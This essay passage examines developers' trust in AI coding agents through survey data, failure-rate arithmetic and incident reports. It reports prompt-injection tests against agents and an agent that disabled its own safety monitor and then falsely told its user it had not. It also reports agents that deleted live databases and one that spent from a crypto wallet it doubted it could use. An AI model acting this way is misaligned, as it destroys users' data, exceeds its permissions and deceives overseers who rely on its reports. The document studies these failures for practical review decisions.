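For a time, Stack Overflow's surveys showed trust in AI falling as its use spread, though trust should presumably have risen if heavier users trust AI more. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Favourable views of the tools fell from 72.0% to 59.7% between 2024 and 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that trust in the accuracy of AI output dropped from 40% to 29%. Another set of Stack Overflow figures for 2025 puts trust in AI's accuracy at 33% and distrust at 46%.

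Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, which it calls "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 2026 survey offered different answer choices from the 2025 one, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
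| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% figure includes everyone who trusts AI under some condition. A developer who said in the 2025 survey that she distrusted AI's accuracy could have chosen "when I can easily verify the output" a year later without changing her mind. If we count only people who trust AI for many tasks, the 2026 figure is 23%, which is lower than any of the 2025 figures. So we cannot tell from the new question whether trust rose or fell.

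The drop from 2024 to 2025 is also uncertain, because the 2025 survey added a neutral answer to the question about trust. Developers with mixed feelings no longer had to take a side, which could have reduced the share who said they trusted AI. The new answer is unlikely to explain the whole change in opinion, since unfavourable views of AI tools, which the survey measured separately, rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. In 2026, favourable views recovered slightly to 62%.

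Average trust among users can fall even if every individual's trust grows. Imagine 100 developers, 44 of whom use AI and 22 of whom use it and trust it. Two years later, 24 of the original 44 users trust it, and 35 more developers have started using it, but only seven of these new users trust it. The share of users who trust AI has dropped from 50% to 39%, although nobody has lost trust in it. This explanation works only to the extent that the survey question is limited to users. A survey of all 100 developers both times would already have counted the sceptical newcomers in the first year.

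Vella and Blincoe point out that Stack Overflow also surveys different people each year, so its results cannot show how any one developer's view changes. Our World in Data, which publishes the survey's figures on AI use, notes that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. This matters more as AI replaces those visits, and in 2026, 64% said they visited less for simple questions. If the developers who trust AI most have stopped visiting altogether, the survey will increasingly miss them.

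People also have different work in mind when they answer these surveys than they did a few years ago. A developer asked about AI's accuracy in 2023 might have thought of a suggested line of code, while in 2026 she might think of an agent's 400-line change. She could trust AI more than she used to on every task she gave it in 2023 and still report less trust overall, because she now gives it harder tasks. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that daily use of AI agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

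Some developers may really have trusted AI less while using it more. In the 2025 survey, 66% said they had run into answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Such a tool can still save time, and an employer may expect developers to use it whatever they think of it. They then rely on AI without trusting it much, and review can become less thorough if the extra output fills the queue.

Developers' stated caution and the thinner review at He and colleagues' company can both be real. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the survey of 239 practitioners, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than people's, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, while 19.4% would block a person's. The extra comments on AI-authored changes at the company fit this relative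 caution. But with twice as many changes to review, reviewers can be warier of an agent's work than of a colleague's and still read both less closely than they used to.

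## Agent failures: how rare, how predictable, how costly

The harm from lighter review depends on how agents fail. Suppose the billing developer's agent leaves a fault in one change out of 200. The faults may be scattered at random, cluster in certain kinds of work, or appear together after a new model or setting is introduced. A long clean record justifies a different amount of trust in each case, even though the average failure rate is the same.

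### What 300 clean changes are worth

If an agent's faults occur at random, a developer can't predict which changes will be faulty. A clean record is most useful in this case, because it lets her estimate the risk of reading none of the changes. After 300 changes that she knows were free of faults, her best estimate of the failure rate is 0.33%, with an upper limit of about 1%.

Now suppose the agent never gets an invoice layout wrong but mishandles one in ten time-zone changes, which make up one in 20 of all changes. The average is still one fault in 200. Only about 15 of her 300 changes involved time zones, and there is a 21% chance that all 15 were fine. For time-zone code alone, her record supports an estimate of 1/17, or about 6%, which is high enough that she should read even a time-zone change to the sales report. If the company expands abroad and half the work involves time zones,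 the overall failure rate rises to 5% even though the agent is the same. But once she knows where the agent goes wrong, she can skip 95% of its changes and still review every faulty one.

Finally, suppose the vendor releases a new version every 50 changes, and one version in 20 is bad and fails a tenth of the time. The average is again one fault in 200. Her 300 changes covered only six versions, so she has only six observations of version quality. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next version is bad is one in eight. Her colleagues' clean records add little because they used the same six versions, but the first colleague to lose files can warn everyone else. Reading the first 20 changes after each release would also help. If she catches half of the faults in them, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one when the version is bad.

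### Scattered, clustered or sudden

Running the same task many times would help separate random faults from those that depend on the task. V and colleagues call consistency across similar prompts and environments "stability", and suggest that people discussing trust in coding agents examine it less than correctness. A developer usually sees an agent attempt each task only once, so she can't tell whether it would succeed every time or only seven times in ten.

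A security test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 did use repeated runs. The testing company Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while working, and ran each one ten times. The attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model running in its Codex coding agent with automated review. Those successes could have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from as few as five that worked nearly every time. The published totals don't show which, but OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that involved a browser, so the kind of task predicted some of the failures.

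None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with Anthropic's automated check. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.4% by the 3/n rule. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the sample is closer to 72 observations and the limit is about 4%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and resisting an attack is a different skill from writing correct code, so the test is weak evidence of how often either company's agent gets a tax rate wrong.

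An update can improve a tool overall and still make it fail on cases it used to handle. Anthropic strengthened its automated check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Someone who had learned exactly what the old check could handle would have been wrong about a few cases after the upgrade.

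In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 lost files in similar ways. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". The deletions were most common when users had given the agent full access to the computer without an automated reviewer or a sandbox to limit what it could reach. The model would mistakenly delete the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes one such case, in which the investor Matt Shumer reported losing most of the files in his home folder during a clean-up task.

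Months of good results with an earlier model would have given these users little warning, but the dangerous setting was recognisable in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company also paused internal access to a new long-running model after it misbehaved in ways existing tests had missed, then restored limited access with more monitoring.

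#### Warnings from the agent

Agents sometimes express doubt before they do something wrong. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test, questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission to use it, and then spent money from it. A monitor that reads this reasoning could flag such doubts. It is hard to say how reliable those flags would be, because these cases all ended badly. If agents voice the same doubts a thousand times as often before behaving properly, most flags would be false alarms.

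An agent's statements to its user are a less dependable guide. A user whose database was wiped by a Replit agent in July 2025 told Fortune (2025) that the agent's account of what it had done was wrong and that he should have challenged it. Developers therefore have reason to check a confident summary, particularly if it is all they read.

### Failed tests and real harm

Code that passes a benchmark may still be unfit to merge. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test. She also reports that CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, analysed 470 GitHub pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code.

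Neither figure counts faults that reached customers, since reviewers may reject working code because it is clumsy and can fix an issue before merging. CodeRabbit's David Loker told Nolan about a more dangerous fault, in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on a wrong assumption about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have crashed the live database. Loker also said that companies can easily measure how much more code they produce, but not its later effects. Revert counts, like those at He and colleagues' company, measure only some of those effects.

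Serious misconduct by agents appears to be much rarer than ordinary faults. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is at most one such alert for every 10,000 runs. But the monitor checks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intentions or the company's rules, so it would not flag an honest mistake in an invoice. The count also leaves out any misconduct the monitor failed to recognise.

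It is therefore much safer to assume that agents rarely go rogue than that they rarely produce bugs. But an agent's record can look clean because its rogue behaviour has not yet been discovered. Forlini reports that in October OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June 2026, three of which it had not known about until August or September. Anyone who had assessed its agents in July would have counted those three as successes. A billing team has far less monitoring than OpenAI and may take even longer to notice such incidents.

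### Harm in flagged Claude Code sessions

Anthropic compared harm in Claude Code sessions where users approved actions themselves with harm in sessions where its automated check approved them. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

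Harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checking. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, which are the ones most likely to contain trouble, so they are not failure rates for Claude Code. If Anthropic's systems flag one manual session in 100, 6.3% of flagged sessions is 63 out of every 100,000 sessions. If they flag one in 1,000, it is about six. The true total would also include harm in sessions the systems did not flag. Anthropic has not published the share of sessions it flags, so a developer cannot use either percentage as her *p*.

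The comparison between the two modes has the same problem. Suppose the systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 3,000 of every 100,000 automated ones, perhaps because a blocked action makes a flag more likely. There would then be 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with automated checking, so the automated mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flag both kinds of session at the same rate, the automated mode is much safer. Blocked actions are common enough to affect this comparison. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the automated mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one.

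Anthropic gives no session counts either. With 100 flagged sessions of each kind, the difference would be about six harmful sessions against two and could easily be chance, while 63 against 24 in 1,000 of each would be much harder to attribute to chance. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have done different work. Even in sessions with manual approval, a person may not have seen the harmful command, since many users have standing rules that let commands through without a prompt.

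The analysis does show that manual approval lets some serious harm through. This fits Anthropic's experiment on planted commands, in which people did much worse than the automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### What people had approved

By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Those that Forlini describes in detail mostly arose while the company was training or testing models, so we can learn little from them about what people had approved, and more from incidents in ordinary software work. In one of the OpenAI cases, an agent downloaded government data without permission, and the automated grader assessing its work did not consistently mark this as wrong. Replacing a human reviewer with a machine therefore doesn't guarantee that misbehaviour will be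 flagged.

#### A course database

Alexey Grigorev runs a free online school for data engineers. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file recording what exists. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he had switched to a new laptop and left that file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process.

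He then asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old file across, and did not notice when the agent replaced the new file with it. The agent proposed having Terraform delete everything it had created, and he thought that sensible. But the file now in use described the live system, so the command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division restored the database a day later from a copy he could not see.

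In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had turned off permission prompts but did see the agent's proposal and agree to it. He could have caught the mistake by reading Terraform's list of what it was about to delete, but not by reading the command more carefully, because the same command had been harmless before the file changed. Suppose reading the list takes five minutes, at $100 an hour, and always reveals the mistake. If losing the database costs $50,000, reading the list is worthwhile if more than one such command in 6,000 would delete the database.

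Past success was only part of the reason he didn't check. He writes that he relied too much on the agent, but he also teaches Terraform and was confident in his understanding of the system. The agent had also given him a useful warning to keep the new project's infrastructure separate, which he overruled to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

#### A car-rental database

Two months later, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running a Claude model, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took about nine seconds and required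 no confirmation.

Crane had approved the job but had no chance to approve the deletion, so reading commands or code more closely at that moment could not have prevented it. An earlier check might have, by revealing that the agent had an access key with full permissions and that the hosting company, Railway, still ran an old interface that deleted data immediately. Crane told ABC News that he had thought his company was protected. He had wrongly trusted the safeguards around the agent at least as much as the agent itself.

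#### A removed monitor

The third incident is closer to ordinary code review. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that was moving a program to a new version. The agent removed the program's connection to a safety monitor to match an example it was following, then told the user it had not. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October and said it had no satisfying explanation for this kind of behaviour.

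The user had asked for a routine migration. Someone who read the changed code would have had a good chance of noticing that the connection was gone, but relying on the agent's report would have made them wrongly more confident in the work. The billing developer, who by her seventh month reads the summary and checks that the tests pass, would probably have approved the migration.

#### Which failures become public

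These cases can't show how common each type of failure is. A missing database is obvious within minutes and makes a good news story, while an invoice error may never appear in a collection of incidents. Such collections also depend on who chooses to publish. Of the 24 cases from public sources in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and 13 of those concern a single model. That may reflect how openly Anthropic reports as much as how its models behave. METR also cautions that public accounts often contain very little information.

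The databases in the first two cases were recovered, so the worst outcome was a day or so of disruption. But Grigorev had not known that his backups would disappear with his database, and his recovery depended on luck. Developers may be as wrong about whether they can undo a failure as about how likely it is.

### Whether checking recovers

Grigorev became much more careful at first. He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and decided to review every plan and carry out every deletion himself. In the later interview with Rootly, he focuses more on protections that don't depend on his attention, such as separate backups and a setting that blocks deletion. He does not want to go back to working without agents, and says he is probably still too confident in his Terraform skills.

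Crane also kept using agents every day and told Leib it would be "stupid not to". The documented change came from Railway, which now delays deletions made through the old interface so that customers can reverse them. Neither case includes a measure of how closely anyone read the agents' work before and after the failure.

After a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing an email from senior vice-president Dave Treadwell, that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the report and Amazon's denial that any such requirement exists. Amazon also says in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false.

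Amazon says none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says it has since updated its guidance. If this account is right, having a senior engineer read the code might not have helped unless they also questioned the advice behind it.

Treadwell also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to internal documents obtained by CNBC and described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). That could be true even if there was no sign-off rule for AI-assisted work, because the extra checks could apply to critical systems whoever wrote the code. Checking critical systems more closely, regardless of who wrote the code, would also be the better policy under the inspection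 inequality, which ties scrutiny to how much damage a fault would do.

An outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 led to a similar dispute. A senior employee told The Stack that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool, according to GeekWire. Amazon added safeguards but denied that the agent was at fault, The Stack reports.

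A sign-off rule would restore approvals, but not necessarily scrutiny. Senior engineers already have plenty of AI-written code to deal with. In a 2025 survey that Nolan cites, nearly 30% of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. If each of them has to approve more changes with no extra time, some of the new approvals will probably be silent. A company would have to measure what reviewers do to find out whether checking had recovered, and keep measuring after their memory of the outage fades.

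It can be reasonable for developers to read less of an agent's work after a failure if their response has made the next failure less damaging. Grigorev now has an automated job that restores his database from a backup every night and tests that the copy works, so he has less to lose from another careless approval. The billing developer could do the same for her customer records, but backups would not help her with a wrong tax rate that has been in every copy since March.
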